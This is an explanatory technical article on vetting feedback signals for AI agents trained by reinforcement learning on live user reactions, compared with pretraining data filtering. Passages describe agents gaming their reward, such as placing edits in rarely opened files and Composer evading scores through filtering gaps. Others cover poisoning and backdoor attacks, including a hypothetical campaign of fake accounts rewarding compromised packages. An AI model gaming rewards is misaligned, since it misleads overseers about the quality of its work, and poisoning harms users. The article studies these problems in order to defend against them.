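# Quality Control of Feedback Signals for AI Agents That Learn in Real Environments

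## Feedback signals and how an agent learns from them

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as answer. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, runs commands and changes code, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring system rates the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make well-rated behaviour more likely. Most of these ratings used to come from simulated tasks that developers built. Companies now also draw them from ordinary use, for example from whether a programmer keeps the agent's code.

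A feedback signal is any observation after an agent's action that the developer turns into a score or a correction for training. These signals are the only information used in training about what the developer wants. If the scores are wrong often enough, or wrong in a consistent direction, the agent's behaviour changes to match them. Quality control means finding such errors and deciding what to do with the data that contain them.

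### Policy, reward and update

Training treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the software company Cursor, describes a coding agent that receives a prompt and a codebase and takes a series of actions, each calling one or more tools. The policy takes the tools' responses into account when it picks the next action. The whole attempt is called a rollout. A single number, the reward, then rates the result, in Composer's case for correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice. Chatbot training often treats each response as an independent case, but an agent's early actions shape the situations it meets later. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training therefore has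 to aim at the return from the whole sequence.

An update changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils a large family of algorithms down to one expression:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights and π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. Ψ is a score for how good the action was. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely, a negative Ψ makes it less likely, and a Ψ further from zero means a bigger step. Feedback, including any errors in it, enters the expression only through Ψ.

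The raw reward makes a poor Ψ, because on an easy task almost any output scores well. Trainers prefer the advantage, which measures how much better an output did than others for the same prompt. A popular way to compute it comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. The policy produces a group of G outputs for one prompt, and each output's advantage is

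A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward of output i and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct. Each answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The table shows the advantages when all four answers are scored correctly and when one is scored wrongly, either a correct answer given 0 or an incorrect answer given 1.

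| Scoring | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All four scores correct | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Second answer wrongly passes | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| First answer wrongly fails | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Wrongly passing the bad second answer changes all four numbers. That answer is now reinforced as strongly as the good one, and the good answer's reinforcement falls by more than 40%. If the good answer is wrongly failed instead, the agent learns nothing from the four answers because they all get the same score.

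The exact figures depend on conventions. *OR Else* (2026) notes that group size, the variety of rewards and the formula for the standard deviation affect the estimate, and it adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are identical. The table divides the sum of the squared deviations by four. Dividing by three, as statisticians do for samples, would change the first row to +1.5 and −0.5.

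Practitioners disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Cursor doesn't, because dividing magnifies trivial differences in a group where every rollout is equally correct. If the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, for example, the last rollout gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had failed and the others had passed. Small errors in the score are magnified by the same factor. Lambert notes that leaving out the division has a drawback, since hard prompts, where only one or two rollouts succeed, lose weight in training even though they may be the most useful to learn from.

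Live use usually provides no group of outputs to compare, because a user asks once and sees one answer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an online system for personal agents that therefore uses the reward itself as the advantage. This makes feedback quality matter more. When there are four outputs for the same prompt, subtracting the mean reward removes the effect of anything they share, such as a hard task or a grumpy user. That effect remains when there is only one output, so a user who complains about everything lowers the advantage of good and bad outputs alike.

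### Where the scores come from

Feedback comes from people, the software environment and automated graders, which include verifiers, judges and reward models. A verifier is a program or model that checks an output against a reference answer, a test suite or a rule. A judge is a language model that scores outputs, usually by following written instructions. A reward model is a model trained on human or user preferences to predict a score.

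| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating | The user's stated opinion | Users who never rate; faults the user did not notice |
| Reply | Thanks, a correction, a repeated request | Reactions the user does not type; whether the user has changed the request |
| Behaviour, such as keeping or reverting an edit | What became of the output | The reason |
| Environment outcome | An exit code, an error, a changed screen | Whether the step was worth taking; later damage |
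| Verifier | Agreement with a reference, tests or a rule | Qualities outside the check; valid answers that the check did not anticipate |
| Judge | A model's reading of the output and its context | Facts outside that context; the judge's own biases |
| Reward model | A predicted preference | Kinds of output that were rare in its training data |

Verifiers are often the safest of these signals for mathematics, but for software they miss more of what users want. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* criticizes public coding benchmarks for mostly measuring whether code works, when developers also care about its readability, its quality and how the agent behaves during a session. It also found that real requests leave much more unspecified. Cursor draws its internal benchmark from its engineers' own sessions, and the median task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public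 benchmarks. A short request usually has several good solutions, and a test written for one of them can fail the others.

User behaviour is plentiful and requires no extra effort from the user, but it reflects the product as much as the model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a system that suggests code as a programmer types. Microsoft's engineers kept the model fixed but stopped the editor from repeating suggestions that the user had already ignored. Dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.40%. A training program that counted dismissals as bad output would have recorded a large improvement even though the model had not changed. According to the report, a correct edit can also be unwelcome when it appears, so a dismissal need not mean that the code was wrong.

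A user's edit holds more information than a yes-or-no rating because it shows what the output should have been. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares algorithms that treat an edit as a preference for the user's version over the model's, as text to imitate, or as a reward. No single algorithm was best in every setting, but a simple combination of them did best in the two domains tested.

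### One record in a live system

A developer might reward a coding agent when users keep its edits. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a function that misreads dates, and it changes eleven lines. If those lines are still there an hour later, the agent receives a point. This example is hypothetical but modeled on real agents. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions and can release a new version about every five hours.

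The record begins with the action, here the eleven changed lines, and the situation in which the policy chose it. Software in the user's editor then adds the observation by logging what the programmer does, and data pipelines carry the log to the training system. Each Cursor cycle collects billions of tokens (word fragments) of such interactions with the current version of the model.

The system must then attribute the observation to an action. If the programmer deletes the file the next morning, the cause could be the date repair, a different edit, or a change in what the project needs. Wang and colleagues attach a session identifier to every request and separate the agent's main turns from side turns, such as organising its memory, which produce no training data. These records do not identify which step of a long rollout caused the result. Cursor had this problem with a later model. *Introducing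 Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake barely changes the final reward. Cursor inserted a short hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model at that turn towards what it would have done with the hint.

Conversion turns the observation into a number, and the choice of number decides what the agent learns. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, work through a simple version for Tab, Cursor's model for predicting a programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

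0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. The policy should therefore stay silent below that threshold. The reward that Cursor actually used was more complicated, and the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher.

Developers still have to define what counts as a rejection. In a similar experiment, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press the Tab key within ten seconds or edits something else. A programmer who spends twelve seconds reading a long suggestion and then accepts it is therefore recorded as rejecting it. If such rules miscounted a fifth of wanted suggestions as rejected, a policy trained with Tab's simple reward would hold back any suggestion with less than about a 31% chance of being wanted, instead of the intended 25%.

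Next, the system may filter out records that are incomplete, ambiguous or suspicious. This filtering also affects what the agent learns, because an action that leads to a dropped record carries no penalty. Composer twice learned to avoid bad scores through gaps in how Cursor filtered and scored its behaviour.

The update uses the remaining records. Jackson and colleagues say that the objective is noisy and that progress is visible only with large batches. They also want the data to come from the version of the model being trained, or one very close to it, because the policy gradient estimates how to improve the policy that took the actions. Data from an older version record choices that the current one may no longer make. This is the main reason for the short cycle, which works because most users react within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects these reactions to become rarer but clearer as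 agents take on longer jobs.

Before release, Cursor runs the new version through its evaluation suites, including its internal benchmark, to catch significant regressions. It also compares versions in A/B tests, which give different users different models. For Composer 1.5, Cursor reports these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
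| Latency | −10.3% |

All three improved, and an A/B test is much better evidence than a rising training score. But the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and it does not make clear how much the reward depended on persistence and follow-ups. To the extent that it did, the test shows that training improved the measures it targeted among real users, which is a weaker finding than that the code got better. The GitHub Copilot report gives more detail about uncertainty. Its final model, combined with changes to the editor, cut dismissed suggestions per user by 10.06%, but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The estimated changes in how much code users accepted and kept were slightly negative and also not significant.

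Cursor argues that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object to it. This seems right for faults that users notice, but an edit with a subtle security hole would, if it persisted, raise the first figure in the table like any other persisting edit.

Users' reactions have since become part of the training data as well as the reward. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* announced a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens of developers' interactions with agents.

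### From a reply to a score and a correction

Cursor does not publish its scoring rules, but OpenClaw-RL does, and its rules show in detail how a system can derive a score from something as unstructured as a reply. The system takes the score from the next state, which is whatever follows the agent's action, whether that is a user's message, the output of a terminal command, a test verdict or a change on the screen.

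A judge reads the agent's action and the next state, then votes +1, −1 or 0. It is instructed to vote +1 if the user says thanks or moves on to something else, or if a tool call runs without errors. It votes −1 if the user asks the agent to retry, rephrase or change something, and 0 if the follow-up is unrelated or unclear. The system can collect several votes and take the majority.

These rules are sensible, but each one causes some scoring errors. A user who gives up and moves on looks like a satisfied one. A pointless tool call that runs without an error gets +1. The instructions also forbid the judge to treat a change request as a neutral new instruction, so the judge penalizes the agent when a programmer sees a working blue button and decides that green would be nicer.

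The judge also decides whether the next state contains a useful correction. If a user writes "you should have checked the file first", a score of −1 discards most of the message. The judge instead condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences, and the system appends the hint to the original prompt. The same model, now with the hint in view, computes fresh probabilities for the words of the response it has already given. Training then moves the model without the hint towards the model with it. For a candidate token v at some point in the response, the advantage is

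A_v = w_v · clip(log π(v | s, hint) − log π(v | s), −C, +C)

where w_v gives more weight to tokens that the model was already likely to choose, and the clip keeps a strange hint from causing a huge change. In the personal-agent experiments C was 1, and the sum ran over the four likeliest tokens at each position. The judge writes several candidate hints, and the system picks the one under which the model's likeliest tokens overlap most with its likeliest tokens without a hint.

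By default, the score and the hint have equal weight in the update. A turn with a neutral vote and no hint is not used for training. The two signals complement each other because almost every turn yields a score, but few replies contain a correction worth extracting.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with language models as simulated users. A "student" disliked answers that looked machine-written, a "teaching assistant" wanted detailed grading, and a "teacher" wanted warm comments. Training counted as successful once the agent's first reply suited the user in three sessions in a row. When the three users shared one model, this took 10.3 sessions on average with scores and hints together, 14.1 with scores alone, and 29.7 with hints alone. With a separate model for each user, the combined method needed 15.0 sessions, practically the same as the 15.1 needed by each of two systems that stored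 notes about the user without changing the weights.

The combination clearly beats either signal by itself, at least for preferences of this kind. But the preferences were simple and stable, and a reply counted as meeting them if it had certain surface features: bold text for the student, at least 100 tokens for the assistant, phrases like "well done!" for the teacher. Real users contradict themselves and change their minds, and some may mislead the agent on purpose. Wang and colleagues name such adversarial feedback as an open problem for systems like theirs.

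### True reward, observed reward and kinds of error

The true reward is the score an output should receive given what the designer intended. The observed reward is the score the training system records. In the running example, the designer wants edits that do what the programmer needed without breaking anything else, and the system records whether the edited lines remain in the code. A false positive is a bad output that receives a reward, such as a faulty date repair that nobody checks. A false negative is a good output that receives none, such as a sound repair that the team deletes when it drops the feature.

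How often these mistakes occur matters less than what they depend on. Write r* for the true reward, r for the observed one, x for the task and y for the output. An error is random if

P(r | r*, x, y) = P(r | r*)

which means that, once the true reward is fixed, neither the task nor the output affects the chance of a wrong score. A logging fault that swaps "kept" and "reverted" for one edit in fifty, whatever the edit, is random in this sense. The rates for good and bad outputs may differ.

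An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the task or the output. For example, an agent that learns from whether its edits survive will get misleading feedback on files that people rarely open, where even bad edits survive, and on files that a build tool regenerates every night, where even good edits are overwritten.

An agent can exploit systematic false positives when its policy can produce them often enough for training to reinforce them. If the agent can choose where to put its code, and code in neglected files nearly always survives, training will favour neglected files. The observed reward rises but the true reward does not, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent doesn't need to intend to cheat. If it occasionally makes such an edit by chance, the training update makes similar edits more likely. In overwritten files, by contrast, the agent loses reward it deserved.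 It may learn to avoid those files, but it cannot gain undeserved reward from them.

Feedback can also be delayed, meaning that the evidence that matters arrives after the system has recorded a score or moved on to a new policy. For example, the date repair works for the first hour but fails on 29 February. With a five-hour update cycle, hundreds of versions of the agent may have been replaced by then.

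Feedback is confounded when a third factor influences both what the agent did and the response it received. For example, programmers close to a deadline write terse requests, which lead the agent to make small patches, and they also accept any code that runs. Small patches will then look better than they are, even if every log entry is accurate, because the deadline affected both the size of the patches and the programmers' willingness to accept them.

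Adversarial feedback, or poisoning, comes from someone who wants to change how the agent behaves for other people. An attacker might open many accounts, ask for code that needs a particular software package, and keep every edit that installs a compromised one. Each record would look like it came from a satisfied user.

The categories overlap. The attacker's reactions are also systematic errors because they depend on which package the edit installs, and a long delay can hide an exploitable error until the agent's habit is well established. It is rarely possible to tell from a single reverted edit which kind of error, if any, caused the revert.

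## How vetting feedback differs from filtering pretraining text

Before an agent learns from people's reactions, its model is pretrained on trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. The training program adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of the next token. Developers have spent years learning how to choose that text, so their methods are the obvious starting point for vetting feedback. Some of these methods transfer well, but others work only because a web page stays the same whatever the model does.

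### A pretraining filter, step by step

The Allen Institute for AI built the Dolma 3 dataset for its Olmo 3 models and published the whole recipe. The process described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) starts with 104 snapshots, up to the end of 2024, of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program extracts the readable text from the HTML. Simple rules then remove pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages full of symbols, internal repetition or stock spam phrases. A small language classifier keeps only English pages.

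Three rounds of deduplication follow. The first computes a fingerprint of each text and keeps one copy per fingerprint. The second finds near-copies, such as one article under two headers, and keeps the most recently crawled version. The third removes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more within the remaining pages, leaving at least one occurrence of each.

| Step | Share removed | Web documents left |
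|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | – | 252.6 billion |
| Rules | 84.6% | 38.8 billion |
| Exact copies | 67% | 12.8 billion |
| Near-copies | 23% | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | 14% of bytes | 9.7 billion |
| Sampling by topic and quality | about 67% | 3.15 billion |

The sampling step uses two learned classifiers. One sorts pages into 24 topics. The other scores quality by how closely a page resembles instruction data, plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations rather than ordinary web text. Within each topic, the team divides the pages into 20 tiers by score, then drops low tiers and repeats high ones. In one example sampling curve, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. The final mix contains about 1.2% as many web documents as the team started with.

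Developers also filter for safety. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is typical. It removes sexual content and unneeded personal data, and it removes duplicates to keep the model from memorising text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) went further and tried to keep a model from learning about biological threats. Their keyword list passed more than 91% of documents without further review, and a trained classifier examined the rest. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining set. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers measured no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, although they could still use such information when somebody supplied it in the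 prompt.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so dropping whole documents also removes good text. The Olmo team had a related problem with personal data in PDFs, because an author's name and employer belong on a conference paper, but the same details on a bank statement are private. They had a language model identify the type of each document, then applied rules for that type. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

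Developers test such choices by training small models. To set the proportions of topics, Ettinger and colleagues trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on a different mix. They fitted a regression for each task to predict performance from the mix, then searched for the mix with the best predicted average. Models this small often score no better than chance on benchmarks, so the team measured how well they predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. In a check on models with a billion parameters, the chosen web mix lowered bits per byte by an average of 0.056 compared with the natural proportions. Performance worsened on 13 of 54 tasks, by no more than 0.035 on any of them.

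*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a whole pipeline by training identical models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from each of five datasets. Its own dataset averaged 48.07% over ten benchmarks, compared with 46.25% for DCLM, the best of the four rivals. The difference varied widely by benchmark. The paper's dataset scored 8 points higher than DCLM on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but 2.6 points lower on Winogrande, a test of common sense. These gains are worth having in a model that costs millions to train, but they are modest and uneven for a process that discards most of the web.

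### What carries over

A developer can train a classifier to score feedback records much as the Olmo team scored web pages. The training examples have to come from a trusted check, a more reliable but resource-intensive evaluation of a small share of cases, which shows which recorded scores were right. Developers can also borrow the arrangement that O'Brien and colleagues used, so that simple rules screen every record and only the doubtful ones go to a judge that takes more resources.

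However, pretraining filters show that poorly calibrated thresholds can discard useful data. Li and colleagues found that the standard rules would have kept 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion documents, whereas recalibrated rules kept 34.2 billion. One cause was a rule against pages with too few letters, which is meant to catch garbled text but also removes mathematics. A feedback filter could have the same problem if it discounts feedback from programmers who reject most suggestions, because some of them are working on the hardest code.

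Deduplication carries over to feedback as a limit on how much any one source can influence training. Li and colleagues found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of pages built from one template, such as tax calculators that differ only in the place and the rate. With feedback, the limit applies to each account, company or script. A programmer who accepts 3,000 suggestions a day should not count 300 times as much as one who accepts ten.

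Similarity between feedback records is a poor reason to remove them. If 200 unrelated programmers revert the same kind of edit, their agreement is strong evidence that the edit is bad. Even for web text, Ettinger and colleagues treat the number of copies as a weak sign of quality, though they gave up that signal to control repetition themselves. Automatic matching is also error-prone. In tests by Li and colleagues, 37.5% of the matches in the highest similarity band were false, and requiring several matches before removing a document lowered this to 28.03%. A cap on feedback should therefore apply to each source and preserve agreement between independent sources.

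Developers can also test a feedback filter as they would a pretraining filter, by its effect on the trained model, if nothing else differs between the models being compared. *AICC* (2025) describes a test of text extraction in which both datasets went through identical later filters, so any difference between the models had to come from the extraction. A developer could train two copies of an agent on the same week's feedback, one with a new filter and one without, and compare them using a trusted check. Such a comparison can be enough to choose a filter in pretraining, but in live use the two agents would then behave differently and collect different feedback, so the test covers only the first round.

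### Where feedback differs

| | Pretraining document | Feedback record |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Somebody wrote it before training began | The policy acted and somebody or something reacted |
| Likely fault | Bad text | A wrong score, even on good text |
| Evidence for judging it | Mostly the document itself | The task, the user's situation and the model version |
| Effect on training | Makes similar text more likely | Makes similar behaviour more or less likely |
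| Complete | When the crawler saves it | Sometimes months after the action |
| Who can adapt to the filter | Web authors, slowly | Users, attackers and the policy, within days |

The effect on training is the easiest difference to state exactly. If a filter gives a document the weight w, the document's contribution to the pretraining update is

Δθ ∝ w · Σ_t ∇ log π(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the token at position t. This has the same form as the update in reinforcement learning, with w in place of Ψ. For a page in Dolma 3, w is 0 if the pipeline discards it and can reach about 7 if the page is very good. It is never negative. An advantage can be negative, so an error in a score can reverse the update as well as change its size. A junk page that gets through the filter wastes some compute and teaches the model some bad prose, but a good rollout with a bad score teaches the policy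 to avoid what it did right. Discarding works differently too: removing a page removes its influence, whereas removing a bad rating can leave a fault unpunished.

A single score also holds very little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that pretraining computes a loss on every token, while reinforcement learning gets one number, often just success or failure, for a rollout that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, policy-gradient methods yield roughly one bit per episode. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 could store about three bits in its weights for each token of its training text. That figure measures capacity, not what the model learned, but it suggests that pretraining might extract much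 more information from a long document than reinforcement learning gets from an episode.

One bit is in fact the most that a yes-or-no reaction can carry. If a proportion p of reactions are positive, the average information in each is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which reaches one bit only when p is a half. If users object to 3% of edits, each reaction carries about 0.19 bits. Yet that reaction sets the direction of the update for every token in the rollout. A web page with one false sentence among fifty true ones still teaches mostly true things. A wrong rating has no other parts to outweigh it, and only other ratings can correct the damage. This is one reason why live training needs large batches.

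A wrong score is also hard to spot by reading. Suppose the agent's repair of the date function is tidy and well explained but wrong, and the programmer thanks the agent without running it. A classifier like the one for Dolma 3 would probably rate the conversation highly, which would be a fair judgment of the text. To find the error, somebody has to check the score against independent evidence, for instance by running the repaired function on a few dates.

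Much of the evidence needed to check feedback lies outside the record. The same eleven lines of code can be correct in a codebase that writes the day before the month and wrong in one that writes the month first. Personal data in PDFs posed a milder version of this problem because the type of document was visible on the page. A feedback pipeline that stores only the agent's output and the user's verdict has usually discarded the context needed to check that verdict later.

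The value of a feedback record also depends on which model produced it. Any developer can train on Dolma 3 for years, and its best pages are worth using several times. But feedback becomes less useful with each model update, because training needs actions from the current policy or one close to it. Cursor warns that training Composer on older data would also raise the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

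A trainer can still use records from an earlier version of the agent by reweighting them. If the earlier version chose an action 20% of the time and the current version chooses it 2% of the time, the record can be given a tenth of its usual weight. This correction becomes erratic as the versions grow more different, because a few records whose actions have become much more likely get very large weights. Carefully vetted feedback therefore does not stay useful for as long as a clean text corpus does.

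Because the policy generates its own data, errors can also multiply. A spam page in a text corpus remains one page, or at most a few copies. But suppose, to use invented numbers, that one output in 1,000 uses a trick that the scoring rule wrongly rewards, and that each update raises the odds of the trick by half. After 18 updates, more than half of all outputs use it. With an update every five hours, that takes less than four days. Somebody who checked 1,000 records on the first day would find about one bad case and might reasonably conclude that the scores were fine, so developers have to keep measuring the error rate as the policy changes. Pretraining has a slower version of this loop, since models write a growing share of the web, and nobody yet knows whether that does harm.

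Late outcomes, such as the date repair's failure on 29 February, make frequent checking harder. Waiting longer gives better evidence, but about an older model. A developer on a five-hour cycle who waits one day to see whether an edit lasts gets feedback on a policy about five versions old. The makers of a text corpus don't face this trade-off, so they can run slow checks for as long as their budget allows.

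Finally, people can change their behaviour in response to the filter. This also happens on the web. The Olmo team's PDF pipeline drops documents in which spam and search-optimisation keywords make up more than 0.4% of the words, and such keywords exist because authors learned how search engines rank pages. But an author who wants to get past a pretraining filter must wait months for the next model and can hardly tell whether the page made any difference. A user of an agent that learns live can submit ratings, try the next version and adjust within a day. The user need not be malicious. If people notice that only angry complaints change the agent's behaviour, some will start writing angry complaints about trifles. A threshold that worked well on last month's feedback may then fail on this month's because users have adapted to it.

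### How much bad data pretraining tolerates

These differences suggest that feedback needs more careful vetting than text does. Part of the argument is that pretraining can tolerate low-quality text, which Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of Common Crawl with about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of it. They then trained models of different sizes on repeated passes through each version. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions.

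The researchers next added junk text. Random strings of letters hurt small models but did little lasting harm to large ones. Documents with their words in random order were useful. A model with 330 million parameters did better with the original sample plus twice as much scrambled text than with the original sample alone. Scrambling keeps words such as "France" and "Paris" in the same document, which may be enough to teach the model that they are related.

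Filtering is still useful for now because it saves a great deal of compute. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the whole of Common Crawl would become better training data than a standard filtered version only at around 10³⁰ operations of training compute, about 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. That estimate extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool of 240 trillion. But the experiments indicate that most of what filters remove from the web is an inefficient use of training time rather than something that harms the model.

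The important exception is data that Mohri and colleagues call "incorrectly labeled". They expect a model of any size to learn the wrong capital if its training data repeats "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. Such text seems to be rare. When they had a language model classify web pages related to exam questions in four subjects, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

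Feedback comes with no such assurance. Odd tasks and garbled requests resemble the scrambled documents, and a large model may well tolerate them. A wrong reward is more like the sentence about Copenhagen, because it attaches the wrong answer to an otherwise normal situation. Mohri and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, so the parallel is an inference. If it holds, a team with limited time should spend much more of it checking whether the scores are right than whether the transcripts read well.

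### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Deliberate attacks are a harder test of pretraining's tolerance for bad text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of malicious documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training text, which would make very large datasets safer because clean text would dilute the bad. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Here, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

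The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers judged success by how much the trigger increased perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and successful attacks exceeded 200. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no noticeable protection.

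The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. This experiment is closer to learning from feedback than the pretraining runs are, but it used example answers rather than ratings, so it does not show how many false ratings an attacker would need.

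The study has other limits. Its backdoors were simple, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later stages of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that it can, and that among models of up to 4 billion parameters, larger ones were more vulnerable. Nobody has published a comparable experiment at the scale of the leading commercial models.

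Diluting corrupted text with clean text does reduce damage that has no particular target. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C·ε^a, where C and a varied with model size and training time. Dilution does little to weaken a backdoor, perhaps because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the response.

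This means the number of bad records that get through matters more to defenders than their share of the data. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents would force an attacker to publish about 25,000 of them instead of 250. That is a real obstacle, but 25,000 pages are still a tiny fraction of the 9.7 billion left in Dolma 3 after deduplication. For the same reason, a live system may not be safe just because suspicious accounts supply only 0.01% of its ratings.

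Attackers can target both pretraining data and live feedback, but the defender's position differs. Souly and colleagues observe that an attacker on pretraining must choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. With live feedback, the attacker can try again after every release.

Errors in feedback are easier to correct than errors in pretraining text. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, including its final stages, so undoing a serious mistake in the text can mean repeating weeks of training. A developer who finds a bad batch of feedback can return to an earlier version and lose perhaps a few days of learning. The developer can also rerun the agent's code or ask the user what went wrong, but can rarely question the author of a web page. These remedies only help if somebody notices the error while a clean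 version still exists.

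## Random errors in the reward

Errors in the reward are random if their probability depends only on the true reward. They are the mildest kind of error because the policy cannot learn to cause or avoid them. Their effect on training and the correction for it can both be derived with simple algebra. But errors in real feedback rarely fit this definition exactly, and correction has failed in experiments where the errors did not fit it.

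### What remains of the signal

Let the true reward r* be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and write ρ⁺ for the false-positive rate among bad outputs and ρ⁻ for the false-negative rate among good ones. Bad outputs then get an average observed reward of ρ⁺, and good outputs get 1 − ρ⁻. One line covers both cases:

E[r | r*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r*

The factor in brackets is the signal quality J, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is the average score of good outputs minus the average score of bad outputs.

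Training compares outputs with each other, so the constant ρ⁺ drops out. The average observed reward in a group is ρ⁺ plus J times the average true reward, and subtracting it leaves

E[r_i − mean(r)] = J · (r*_i − mean(r*))

Suppose again that the first of four answers is correct and the rest are wrong, and that the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ = 0.1 and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻ = 0.2. With a perfect verifier, the rewards minus their mean are 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. With the faulty verifier, these values average 0.525 and −0.175. Both are 70% of their original size, which matches J = 0.7.

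A live system that produces only one output per request cannot subtract a group mean, so ρ⁺ stays in the score. Adding a constant to every reward makes individual updates noisier but does not change their average direction, because its effects on different actions cancel over many samples.

### Signal quality above, at and below zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, p is the probability that the policy gives a bad output for some prompt, and GRPO changes it at the rate

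dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. If J is above zero, bad outputs die out. If J is zero, good and bad outputs get the same average score and the policy drifts aimlessly. Below zero, bad outputs score better on average, and training drives out the good ones.

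Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a system learns but not the final outcome, as long as J is positive. At J = 0.5, training should need about twice as many steps to follow the same path as at J = 1. That factor describes the average path, but individual updates also vary by chance. If that variation stays the same, the number of records needed to detect the signal grows with 1/J², so a system at J = 0.5 may need about four times as much data.

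The conclusion also depends on training without a KL penalty, a common addition that discourages the policy from moving away from its starting model. With the penalty, training settles where the reward gained by moving further no longer exceeds the added penalty. Random errors weaken the reward signal, so the policy stays closer to its starting model and its final accuracy falls too.

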